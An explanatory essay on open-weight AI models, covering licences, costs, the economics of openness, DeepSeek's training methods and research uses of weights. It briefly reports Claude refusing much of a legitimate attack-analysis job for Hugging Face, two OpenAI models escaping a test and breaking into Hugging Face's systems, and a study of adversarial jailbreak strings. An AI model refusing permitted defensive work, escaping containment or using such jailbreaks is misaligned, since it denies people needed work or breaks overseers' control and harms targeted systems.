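# Open AI models: their part in innovation and why governments fear losing control of them

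## What is made public when an AI model is opened?

Anyone can download an open AI model, run it on their own computers and change it. Its developer has published the file of numbers that makes the model work, and sometimes the code and data behind it. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude, stay on machines their developers control, and everyone else sends requests to them over the internet. Open models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, from American companies including Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, and from a few non-profits and public bodies. Supporters credit open development with much of the field's innovation. Governments worry about it because nobody can recall a model's file after thousands of people have copied it.

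Both views depend on what exactly leaves the developer's hands, and the word "open" covers very different answers.

### Models, weights and what they cost

A language model is a large mathematical function. Software breaks text into short pieces called tokens, and the model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process to produce an answer. The function has a fixed structure, called its architecture, which contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A program sets the weights during training. It works through trillions of tokens, compares the model's prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

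Anyone who has a model's weights, and a modest amount of code to run them, has the model. If the weights are replaced with random numbers, the same architecture produces gibberish. *Untangling AI Openness*, by the law and engineering scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), therefore understates the importance of the weights when it likens the architecture to a building's blueprint and the weights to its furniture.

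Making a model costs vastly more than using one. A common rule of thumb counts about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token in training, and about two per weight for every token when the finished model runs. Take an imaginary model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

- Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations if the examples come to 10 million tokens. That is a millionth of the original bill.
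- Running the model to produce a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, thirty billion times fewer than training.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, falls in between. Suppose the imaginary model writes a billion tokens of worked answers and a smaller model, with 10 billion weights, trains on them. Writing the answers takes 2 × 10²⁰ operations and training on them takes another 6 × 10¹⁹, in total less than a twenty-thousandth of the operations used to train the larger model. The smaller model needs its own basic training first, and it rarely picks up everything. Distillation also works on answers bought through a service, without access to the weights, which is why developers of closed models now quarrel with rivals over it.

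These sums leave out staff, data and failed experiments. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which lowers the cost of both training and running them. Training a model still costs vastly more than running it. This gap explains most of the appeal of open models, because the developer has already paid for the training and everyone else pays only to run them.

Amazon (2026) measured the average cost of running two open models on software-engineering tasks at $1.41 a task for its own model, Ergo, and $1.58 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open AI, reports that the price of using the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. But someone still has to own or rent the machines. The download page for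 Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, many times the memory of a single AI chip. When Mozilla asked 1,411 developers what made open models hard to use, the most common answer, at 27%, was the cost of infrastructure or computing.

### The parts a developer can publish

Weights give an outsider the most practical power. A hospital can use them to run a model on patient records that never leave the building. A researcher can examine the calculations inside the model, and a company can fine-tune it for its own trade. AI Singapore, a national programme, built a model for Southeast Asian languages this way, starting from Alibaba's Qwen.

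Developers can release two kinds of code. Inference code runs the finished model and shows its architecture. Developers who publish a model's weights nearly always publish this code too, because the weights are of little use without it. Training code shows how the developer produced the weights. Outsiders who have it, along with suitable data and a great deal of computing power, can repeat the training, check the developer's account of it and try variations.

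When developers publish training data, outsiders can look for the causes of a model's behaviour. They can also check whether test questions slipped into the training text, or whether the developer used private or illegal material. Nobel and colleagues recall that the Stanford Internet Observatory found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset used to train popular image generators. The discovery counts against that dataset, but it also supports publishing datasets, because outsiders could not have checked a private one.

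Documentation (technical reports and "model cards") describes how the developer built and tested the model and where it fails. It takes little effort to publish, and its quality varies a lot.

An open model also comes with a licence, the legal permission to use what has been released. Copyright law reserves rights to the creator by default, so developers need a licence to waive them. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache require little beyond credit to the original author. "Copyleft" licences, the best known being the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. Some developers write custom licences with other restrictions. All of these licences rely on courts and contracts, so they cannot physically stop a person who has the file from ignoring the terms.

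A customer of a closed model gets none of these parts. The customer types into a chat window, or connects software through an application programming interface (API), and receives text back. The developer can log requests, block some, raise the price, replace the model or close the account. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but the altered model stays on their servers. Once the weights are public, whoever runs a copy has this control over it and can choose whether to keep the developer's safeguards.

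In July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The company was about to publish the weights, which would let other firms serve the model from their own machines.

### Open in some respects, closed in others

Nobel and colleagues argue that classifying AI systems as simply "open" or "closed" misleads policymakers. They divide an AI system into eight components, each of which can be open to a different degree: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application people use, and human labour.

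It is useful to consider the parts of a model separately because a company can publish one and withhold another. Anthropic, for example, publishes Claude's system prompts but not its weights. System prompts are standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and they can affect what a model says. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler".

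Closed hardware can also limit the use of an open model. Anyone may download Amazon's Ergo, but the company tuned it for its own chips, and it was unclear at release how easily others could run it, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

Nobel and colleagues complain that officials look almost exclusively at weights. That focus seems defensible when the worry is misuse, because once the weights are out, a developer cannot regain control by keeping the data or prompts secret. The complaint is fair for science and accountability, because someone who wants to know why a model behaves as it does needs the data and the training code, and weights are a poor substitute.

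### What counts as open source

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. Under it, people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer has to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". This means enough detail about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", including where the data came from, how the developer filtered it and where others can get it.

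The developer does not have to release all the training data itself, which was the most disputed part of the definition. An article on All Things Open defends this compromise on legal grounds. European law lets developers train on some copyrighted text but not redistribute it, and a rule requiring them to publish every document would exclude any model trained on medical records. The explanatory notes to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, however, list all legally shareable training data among the parts to publish.

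Even with that concession, most models marketed as open source do not meet the Initiative's standard. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the Initiative asks for. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European open-source network, list Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite among the models that do not comply. Nobel and colleagues compared ten leading models and found six with downloadable weights. Of those, only Nvidia's Nemotron-4 came with its training code and part of its data.

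Developers withhold training data for competitive and legal reasons. When users asked about its training set, the French company Mistral cited the "highly competitive nature of the field". Publishing a list of copyrighted books would help their authors sue, and OpenAI already faces several such lawsuits. The "open" label still brings goodwill, and sometimes lighter regulation, so companies have an incentive to use it loosely. Critics call this "openwashing".

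In AI, "open source" primarily means open weights, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in People's Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. Much of the Western press uses the term the same way, so a reader who sees "open source" in a headline can safely assume only that the weights can be downloaded.

Some developers publish nearly everything about their models. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture (Lambert, 2026), lists Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Seattle non-profit Ai2. A Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of its model Apertus. The table compares OLMo with two open-weight models that have different licences.

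| What an outsider can do | OLMo (fully open) | DeepSeek R1 (open weights, permissive licence) | Llama 3.1 (open weights, custom licence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and fine-tune it privately | Yes | Yes | Yes, within Meta's list of acceptable uses |
| Build a commercial product on it | Yes | Yes | Yes, but companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's separate permission |
| Inspect the training data | Yes | No | No |
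| Repeat the training | Yes, with enough computing power | No | No |

Nobel and colleagues argue that Meta's terms "sharply limit" use and innovation. That looks overstated for the user threshold, which affects only a handful of giant competitors, not start-ups. The list of banned uses, however, applies to everyone. Custom terms are common among the newest releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence, and Amazon wrote one for Ergo.

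### From free software to Kimi

Publishing software so that others could change it became an organised movement in the 1980s. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began the GNU project in 1983 and founded the Free Software Foundation two years later. He held that users should be free to run, study, modify and share their programs, and wrote the General Public License to protect those freedoms. The Open Source Initiative's four freedoms for AI come directly from his. Anyone with the source code and an ordinary computer could rebuild a program, but rebuilding a large AI model also requires training data and a data centre.

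Publishing weights was normal when language models were small. Google released the weights of BERT in 2018. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over 2019, citing the danger of misuse. It never published the weights of the much larger GPT-3, which followed in 2020. Others tried to provide open alternatives, including EleutherAI with GPT-J in 2021 and Meta with OPT in 2022.

Meta's Llama expanded the open-model movement. In February 2023 Meta offered the model's weights to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had leaked them to the public. That July Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. By July 2024 the largest Llama model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, could compete with closed models.

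On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It rivalled leading American systems, and DeepSeek released it under the permissive MIT licence and explicitly allowed others to distil it. Other Chinese developers followed with several strong open models. OpenAI returned to open weights that August with gpt-oss.

Lambert's timeline for 2026 lists only Chinese models up to August, including several versions of Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi K3. In November Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Other current open models include DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Mistral Large 4, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. In Amazon's own comparison of eight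 open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored best on eight of nine public benchmarks, while Ergo scored best on the ninth and on all three of Amazon's in-house tests.

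## Is open development the strongest driver of innovation?

People who defend open models often argue from older cases. Linux, an operating system that anyone may copy and change, runs most of the internet's servers, and biologists everywhere work from a human genome that is free to read. The weaker version of the argument is that openness drives a lot of innovation, because people build noticeably more on an invention when they can use and change it freely. Others go further and claim that openness is the strongest driver, ahead of public research money, patents, competition and sheer spending.

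To test the weak claim, that openness helps innovation, researchers have to find similar inventions that ended up open or closed for reasons unrelated to their promise, then count what people built on each. Economists have done this several times, mostly in biology, and the results favor openness. Nobody seems to have tested the strong claim, that openness drives innovation more than anything else does. That would require measuring openness and each of its rivals on one scale, such as useful inventions per dollar, in the same field and period.

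### How openness could lead to more invention

People can build on an open invention without first having to find the owner, explain their idea and agree on a price, as they would with a closed one. This matters most when nobody can foresee the use. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, give the example of a bacterium that biologists discovered in the hot springs of Yellowstone in the late 1960s and deposited in a public collection, although it had no apparent practical value. More than fifteen years later, Kary Mullis used it in developing the polymerase chain reaction, now the standard way of copying DNA, and won a Nobel Prize. No owner would have thought of offering Mullis a licence. Mullis's employer, the biotechnology company Cetus, patented the technique, so openly shared material contributed to a closed product.

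Openness also lets many people test one design. The programmer Eric Raymond popularized this argument in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay on how the developers of Linux worked. They published unfinished versions early and often, and users with different machines ran into different faults. One person could notice a fault and another could work out its cause. Raymond summarized the argument as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". His evidence came mainly from Linux and an email program he had developed the same way.

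But people do not always inspect code just because they can. OpenSSL, an open encryption library that much of the web used, contained the serious Heartbleed flaw for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Only a handful of people maintained the library.

Eric von Hippel, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has spent a career studying inventions by users. Users often know what they need in detail that they would struggle to explain to a manufacturer, so building it themselves can be easier. In 1976 von Hippel studied 111 improvements to scientific instruments and found that users had built and tested the first version of about four-fifths of the important ones. *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) cites surveys in which between 10% and nearly 40% of a product's users had developed or modified something for their own use. These findings give good reason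 to expect openness to help innovation, because users cannot modify a product that its maker has sealed. They are weaker evidence that openness does help, because many of the scientists were modifying ordinary commercial instruments that nobody had "opened" in any legal sense.

Small firms should gain the most, because a fee that a large company barely notices can stop them. A start-up with ten employees cannot write its own operating system, database and web server. Facebook, for example, began with free versions of all three.

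In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole found fairly ordinary motives for writing software and giving it away. Programmers who contribute to a well-known project build a reputation, which brings job offers and the respect of their peers. Companies contribute when a free program raises demand for something they sell, such as hardware or consulting. Apple and Samsung kept improving the same open web-browser engine, WebKit, while suing each other over phone patents.

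These motives encourage some kinds of work more than others. Programmers can impress their peers with a clever fix to a server program, but mostly not with a clear manual for beginners, so Lerner and Tirole expected open projects to neglect tasks like writing manuals. The history of Linux fits that expectation, since it became dominant on servers but was never widely used on office desktops.

### What happened when access changed

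Simply comparing open and closed inventions would overstate the effect of openness, because people tend to open, store and share the things that already look valuable. Furman and Stern measured this bias by studying biological resource centres, which are public libraries of cells, microbes and DNA that any laboratory can order. Papers whose materials ended up in such a centre drew more than twice as many citations a year as similar papers in the same journals, even without counting any effect of the centre itself.

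Furman and Stern avoided this problem by studying three collections that changed hands by chance. Two moved to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest such centre in the world, in the early 1980s because their host institutes were short of money. The third followed in 1994, when the scientist who ran it took another job. The economists identified 108 papers that had first described materials in these collections, paired each with a similar paper, and tracked citations to both. After the move, citations to the 108 papers rose by 57% to 135%, depending on the statistical method. The effect grew over time, from about 40% in the years just after the transfer to more than 125% ten years later.

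Related papers by the same scientists also gained citations, when they should have lost them if researchers had merely switched from one cell line to another without doing more research. According to *How research goes viral*, MIT News' account of the published paper, the gain was 70% for work in leading journals and 116% for work in lesser ones. This suggests that the centre supplied trust, among other things. Biologists worried about their materials after discovering that dozens of widely used cell lines were really HeLa, a vigorous line of cancer cells that had contaminated them.

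The collections were available and free of patents before the move, so the study measures the effect of having a reliable institution test, store and distribute materials that were already nominally open. This supports openness, but it equally supports public spending on storage and staff. By Furman and Stern's rough calculation, as reported by MIT News, the centres cut the cost of each citation by a factor of ten.

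Patents hindered scientists who worked with genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled two of the techniques for making them. One, Cre-lox, switches off a gene in a chosen tissue, and the other, OncoMouse, produces mice prone to cancer. Researchers who wanted such mice had to buy a costly licence and report to DuPont every year on their progress. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) persuaded the company to accept a one-page form and a small fee instead. Nothing changed for mice made with a third technique, knock-out, so they are a natural comparison group.

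In *Of Mice and Academics*, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) linked 2,171 kinds of mouse to the papers that first described them and tracked later citations to those papers. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, reports that in an early version of the study, citations to papers on the newly opened mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to the others. Most of the increase came from scientists and institutions that had not worked with those mice before, and their papers carried new keywords, which suggests that the research was going in new directions. This is to be expected, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues* (2016), because a laboratory that already has the mice will carry on with what it knows, while a newcomer will not pay a large fee to try an odd idea.

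Aghion and colleagues also found that the rate at which scientists created new mice did not fall. This is encouraging, but DuPont's concession was limited. Russo reported at the time, in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*, that the Cre-lox deal covered NIH and the researchers it funds, and left DuPont free to charge for commercial use. The researchers who gained access had never been the company's most profitable customers.

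The strongest evidence on how restricting access harms innovation comes from the race to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company founded in 1998, published its own draft in 2001. It used contracts to control the genes that only it had sequenced until the public project sequenced them too, which took up to two years. Academics could use the data for non-commercial work. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence.

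Williams compared 1,682 of Celera's genes with 2,851 others sequenced in the same year. By 2009, the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for the others. Laboratories offered a diagnostic test for 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. These gaps exaggerate the harm because the public project had sequenced genes of known medical importance first. Williams therefore added two more comparisons.

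One test followed each Celera gene over time and found that research on it increased once it became free. The other test compared Celera's genes only with each other. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, in an order unrelated to how much scientists had already published on them. The genes re-sequenced in 2003 soon attracted new papers at the same rate as the others, but knowledge about them stayed about a year behind. Taking the tests together, Williams estimates the loss of research and products at 20 to 30%.

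Some scientists put off by Celera's terms may have studied other genes instead, which would make the total loss smaller. Williams also did not try to judge whether Celera's existence left the world worse off. The public project had planned to finish in 2005, but moved its deadline to 2003 after Celera appeared. If Celera entered because it hoped to sell data, a closed business may have sped up the open genome by two years.

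But a later study of patents, by Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019), compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in failed ones and found no sizeable effect on later research. Unlike Celera's contracts, a patent requires the owner to publish the invention. Perhaps lack of access to the thing itself holds people back more than ownership does. If so, the weights of a closed model are closer to Celera's database than to a patent.

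In biology, the weak form of the claim is well supported. Most of the evidence is citation counts, which don't directly measure useful products, and only Williams's data on diagnostic tests come close to doing so. But studies of separate episodes all found an effect of at least a fifth when access to the material itself changed, which is large by the standards of innovation policy.

### What open-source software is worth

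In software, supporters of open development more often cite a dollar figure. In 2024 Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, of Harvard and the University of Toronto, estimated that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to the companies that use it. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the researchers took data on the open-source packages used by tens of thousands of firms and on nearly nine million websites. They counted the lines of code in each package, used a standard formula to convert lines into hours of work, and priced the hours at programmers' wages.

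Writing all the open source software once would cost $4.15 billion. The $8.8 trillion estimate is about 2,100 times larger because it assumes every firm would have to write its own copy of everything it uses. A package that costs $100,000 to write and has 2,000 corporate users adds $100,000 to the first figure and $200 million to the second. The larger estimate depends heavily on assumptions, and the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

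The study's best-known finding is that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. Businesses and other buyers spent about $3.4 trillion on commercial software in 2020, according to the Taipei Times (2024), and adding $8.8 trillion makes the total roughly 3.5 times as large. A critic at Open Path rejects this calculation because it leaves out the option of buying replacements. If free databases vanished, companies would start selling databases, and thousands of customers would share the cost of each. That objection seems right, so the smaller claim that open source saves firms a great deal of money is preferable.

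Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not measure innovation. The replacement value of a sorting program rises each time another firm installs it, even if nobody has changed the program in twenty years. A free copy of a commercial product scores as well as a new program of the same length, and a brilliant fifty-line algorithm scores almost nothing. Testing the claim would also require knowing what programmers would have written if they had not been able to share code, and the method does not estimate that. Santiago Calderón, Guci and colleagues (2022), who also worked from costs, concede in *Measuring the Cost of Open Source Software Innovation on GitHub* that no standard method satisfactorily captures the scope and impact of open-source software.

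About 95% of the value measured in the Hoffmann study comes from some 3,000 developers, according to *Harvard study*, an article on heise online. Raymond's "bazaar" model of open development therefore has a huge number of users but rather few major contributors.

### When opening an invention pays

Every study so far starts from an existing invention, but openness could still reduce innovation if it discouraged people from making the first invention. Scotchmer (1991) explained in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* that when inventions build on one another, the law has the difficult task of rewarding early inventors for the foundation while leaving enough reward for those who improve on it.

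An example with invented numbers shows the two effects. A company can develop a new sensor for $10 million, and the sensor is worth $20 million to its users. Other firms can build products on the sensor, each worth $3 million more to society than it costs to make.

- If the company keeps the design closed, it earns $14 million from sales and licences, and seven follow-on products appear.
- If it publishes the design, ten follow-on products appear, but rivals copy the sensor and the company earns only $6 million.

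The closed sensor leads to seven follow-on products instead of ten, a loss of 30%, which is the top of Williams's range. Society's gain is the value of the sensor plus the value of the follow-on products, minus the cost of development. This excludes the company's earnings, which only move money from users to the company. The closed sensor yields 20 + 7 × 3 − 10, or $31 million, and the open one yields 20 + 10 × 3 − 10, or $40 million.

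So openness is better by $9 million, provided the sensor exists. But a company that expects to earn $6 million will not spend $10 million. If the law obliged it to publish, there would be no sensor and no follow-on products, and society would lose the whole $31 million. The outcome turns on the cost of the first invention:

| Cost of the sensor | Does the company develop it? | Society's gain if closed | Society's gain if open |
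|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Yes, open or closed | $36 million | $45 million |
| $10 million | Only if closed | $31 million | Nothing |
| $16 million | Neither way | Nothing | Nothing |

When the sensor costs $5 million, openness is better for society, but the company will keep the sensor closed if it can, because it makes a profit of $9 million with a closed design and $1 million with an open one. When the sensor costs $10 million, keeping it closed is the better option. With a grant of a little over $4 million, however, the company could afford to publish, and society would get the full $40 million benefit. At $16 million, the sensor can be built only with outside funding. Williams similarly suggests that paying Celera a lump sum and putting the genes straight into the public domain might have served everyone better than two years of contracts.

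In theory, licensing could still get the closed sensor's three missing products made. Suppose a second firm could spend $2 million developing one of them and bring in $5 million. If the two firms agree on a fee before development starts, both gain, because the second firm can still walk away and the sensor's owner will settle for part of the $3 million surplus. If they negotiate afterwards, the second firm has already spent its $2 million and the owner can demand nearly all of the $5 million, so a firm that expects this won't develop the product.

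Early agreement is therefore better for both, but Williams cites a survey of chemical and pharmaceutical licences in which only 23% were agreed that early. The owner often does not know what the follow-on product will cost, so the two sides misjudge what terms the other would accept. The second firm also has to reveal its idea to negotiate, and the owner may copy it.

A government usually has to set one rule for many inventors whose accounts it cannot see. Suppose every project resembles the $10 million sensor, except that some companies have other ways to profit from an open design, such as selling support for it. Let *p* be the share of companies that would drop the project if they had to publish. Openness yields an average of 40 × (1 − *p*) million dollars per project, and closure yields $31 million. Openness therefore yields more if *p* is below 9/40, or 22.5%. More valuable follow-on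 products raise that limit, but never above 30%, because closure still produces seven of every ten follow-on products.

The studies of genes and mice provide good evidence about the seven and the ten, but much less about *p*. The finding that scientists kept creating new mice suggests that *p* is small among academics, who live on salaries and grants. It is probably large among drug companies, which spend years on a compound that a competitor could copy in months.

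### Openness against its rivals

Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) point out in *Intellectual Property* that inventors in the American economy are commonly paid through prizes and research contracts as well as patents. Each of the main rivals to openness as a driver of innovation has its own research literature.

There is good evidence that public funding drives innovation. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues estimated in 2019 that an extra $10 million of NIH funding leads to between two and three additional patents by private firms. The evidence on patents as a driver of innovation is less clear. Petra Moser (2005) studied the exhibits at two nineteenth-century world's fairs and found that inventors from countries without patent laws concentrated on fields such as scientific instruments and food processing, where they could keep their methods secret. Patent law seemed to affect what people invented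 more than how much they invented. Her findings also suggest that when patents disappear, inventors may turn to secrecy instead of openness.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2005 that British firms innovated more as competition increased, up to a point, and less beyond it. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that maintaining the historical pace of progress in computer chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Without that growth in research investment, progress would have slowed badly, no matter how open the industry was.

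These results cannot be used to rank the drivers of innovation because their units cannot be converted into one another. One result is in patents per dollar, another is in researchers per doubling of chip density, and the studies of openness are in citations per paper.

The forces also depend on each other. Taxpayers paid for the open genome, and competition from a privately funded effort brought its deadline forward. NIH negotiated access to DuPont's mice and also funded many of the scientists who used them. Scientists need a salary to make much use of open data, and they get more done with that data than with funding alone. When two forces multiply each other's effects in this way, the question of which contributed more may have no answer, even with perfect measurements.

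The closest thing to a ranking of what drives innovation is *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (2019), in which Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Heidi Williams rated government policies. They judged research tax credits and direct public funding the most effective in the short run, and training more scientists and engineers the most effective in the long run. They did not rate open publication separately. The claim that open development is the strongest driver of innovation is therefore unproven, though some supporters state it as fact.

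Open development could still be the strongest driver of innovation in some fields. This is most likely where the initial invention is cheap and users can improve it, as with a web server, and least likely where the first step is expensive and copying is cheap, as with a new drug. A frontier AI model has features of both. It is very expensive to train and its weights are a file that anyone can copy, but its users are able to improve it.

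## What have open models contributed to AI progress?

Open models have helped AI progress in three main ways. Some of their developers have published new training methods, researchers have used the weights for experiments that closed models do not allow, and companies have got capable models at a fraction of the usual price. There is much better evidence on how many people use open models than on what they have achieved with them. The most capable models still come from closed laboratories. These laboratories have benefited greatly from published research and free software, but not obviously from open weights.

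### DeepSeek's training methods

The best-documented new methods come from DeepSeek. In December 2024 it released V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the company kept the cost down.

A language model uses the earlier text whenever it predicts the next token. To avoid recomputing them each time, the software stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, in every layer of the model. In a long conversation, these lists can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's software compresses them into one short list and stores that instead. With the dimensions of DeepSeek's V3 model, plain attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while DeepSeek's version stores 576, about 57 times fewer. Many rivals already used methods that needed less memory than plain attention, so the practical gain over them was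 smaller.

V3 also uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token. A small router scores groups of weights, called experts, and sends the token to those with the highest scores. If nothing corrects the router, it can send most tokens to a few experts, and the other experts learn little. Developers usually added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead relies mostly on a number added to each expert's score. The training program lowers the number when the expert has had too many tokens and raises it when the expert has had too few. The number affects which experts are chosen but not how much their output counts.

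The model also got more out of its training text by learning to predict further ahead than the next token, and more out of its chips by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The whole training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Newspapers widely repeated that figure as the cost of the model, but it excludes earlier research and trial runs.

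DeepSeek then used V3 as the starting point for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment, R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for a correct final answer in the right format. The model had no human-written solutions to imitate.

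An algorithm called group relative policy optimization, from an earlier DeepSeek paper, turns these rewards into changes in the weights. The model writes several answers to one problem, say sixteen, and software marks each answer 1 or 0. The algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the average mark from its mark and dividing by the standard deviation. If four of the sixteen answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The older algorithm usually needs a second large model to estimate how well an answer is going. The new one doesn't, and according to the original preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it was meant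 to save resources.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek went back to V3 and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (training by reward). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that the larger fine-tuning set had about 800,000 examples.

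| Model after each stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, mainly on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's best answers and other material | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning that also rewards helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8% | 87.6% |

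Training on the readable solutions made the model more useful in general but much worse at mathematics, and later stages restored its mathematical performance. DeepSeek also fine-tuned small open models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's output. These did better than small models trained directly with reinforcement learning, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

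Other developers quickly adopted DeepSeek's methods. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites two papers from February 2025 on adding DeepSeek's compressed attention to existing models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, treats R1's training as the standard reference for reasoning models. DeepSeek, in turn, trained its V4 model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), with Muon, an algorithm that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024 and that DeepSeek's competitor Moonshot adapted to large models.

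Papers probably did more than weights to spread these ideas. Moonshot described a similar way to train a reasoning model in the same week as R1, and others could learn from its paper even though it did not release the weights. DeepSeek's weights also let others test its results and build directly on the model. OpenAI had shown months earlier, with o1, that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, but it kept the details secret. R1 clearly advanced public knowledge, but it is harder to tell whether it advanced the frontier, because closed laboratories may already have known much of what it disclosed.

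### Research that needs the weights

Some experiments are impossible through an API, which returns little more than text. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a model stores a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They scrambled the model's internal representation of the words "Space Needle" so that it no longer output "Seattle", then restored the original values one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring values in certain middle layers had the most effect. The researchers then edited weights in those layers so that a model's output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

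"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", a 2022 paper, describes a method for finding where a language model stores a fact and then changing that fact. The experiments used two open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues ran further tests on GPT-J and found that this way of locating a fact was a poor guide to where an edit would work best. If the original experiments had used GPT-3, outside researchers could not have checked them this way, because OpenAI had not released that model's weights.

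Open weights are also useful for safety testing. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to calculate strings of odd characters that made the models comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, whose weights the researchers had never seen. The attack exposed a weakness in closed models, though an attacker could have used the same method.

Open models can help defenders when a closed model refuses the work. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face first asked Claude to help analyse the attack, but Claude refused much of the job. Staff then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is a good reason to keep an open model available, but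 a weaker argument that defenders need the weights, because Anthropic could have relaxed Claude's refusals for a customer it trusted.

The evidence on smaller languages is thinner. AI Singapore's adaptation of Qwen shows that a public body can build on someone else's weights. *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification* tests existing models, including a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output, but does not adapt one. There are few good measurements of what speakers of such languages have gained.

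Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much scientists use open models overall. Dunivin used software to search 21 million papers and identify 157,446, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a language model in the research itself. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight family. Among papers that used several families, 87% used at least one open-weight family.

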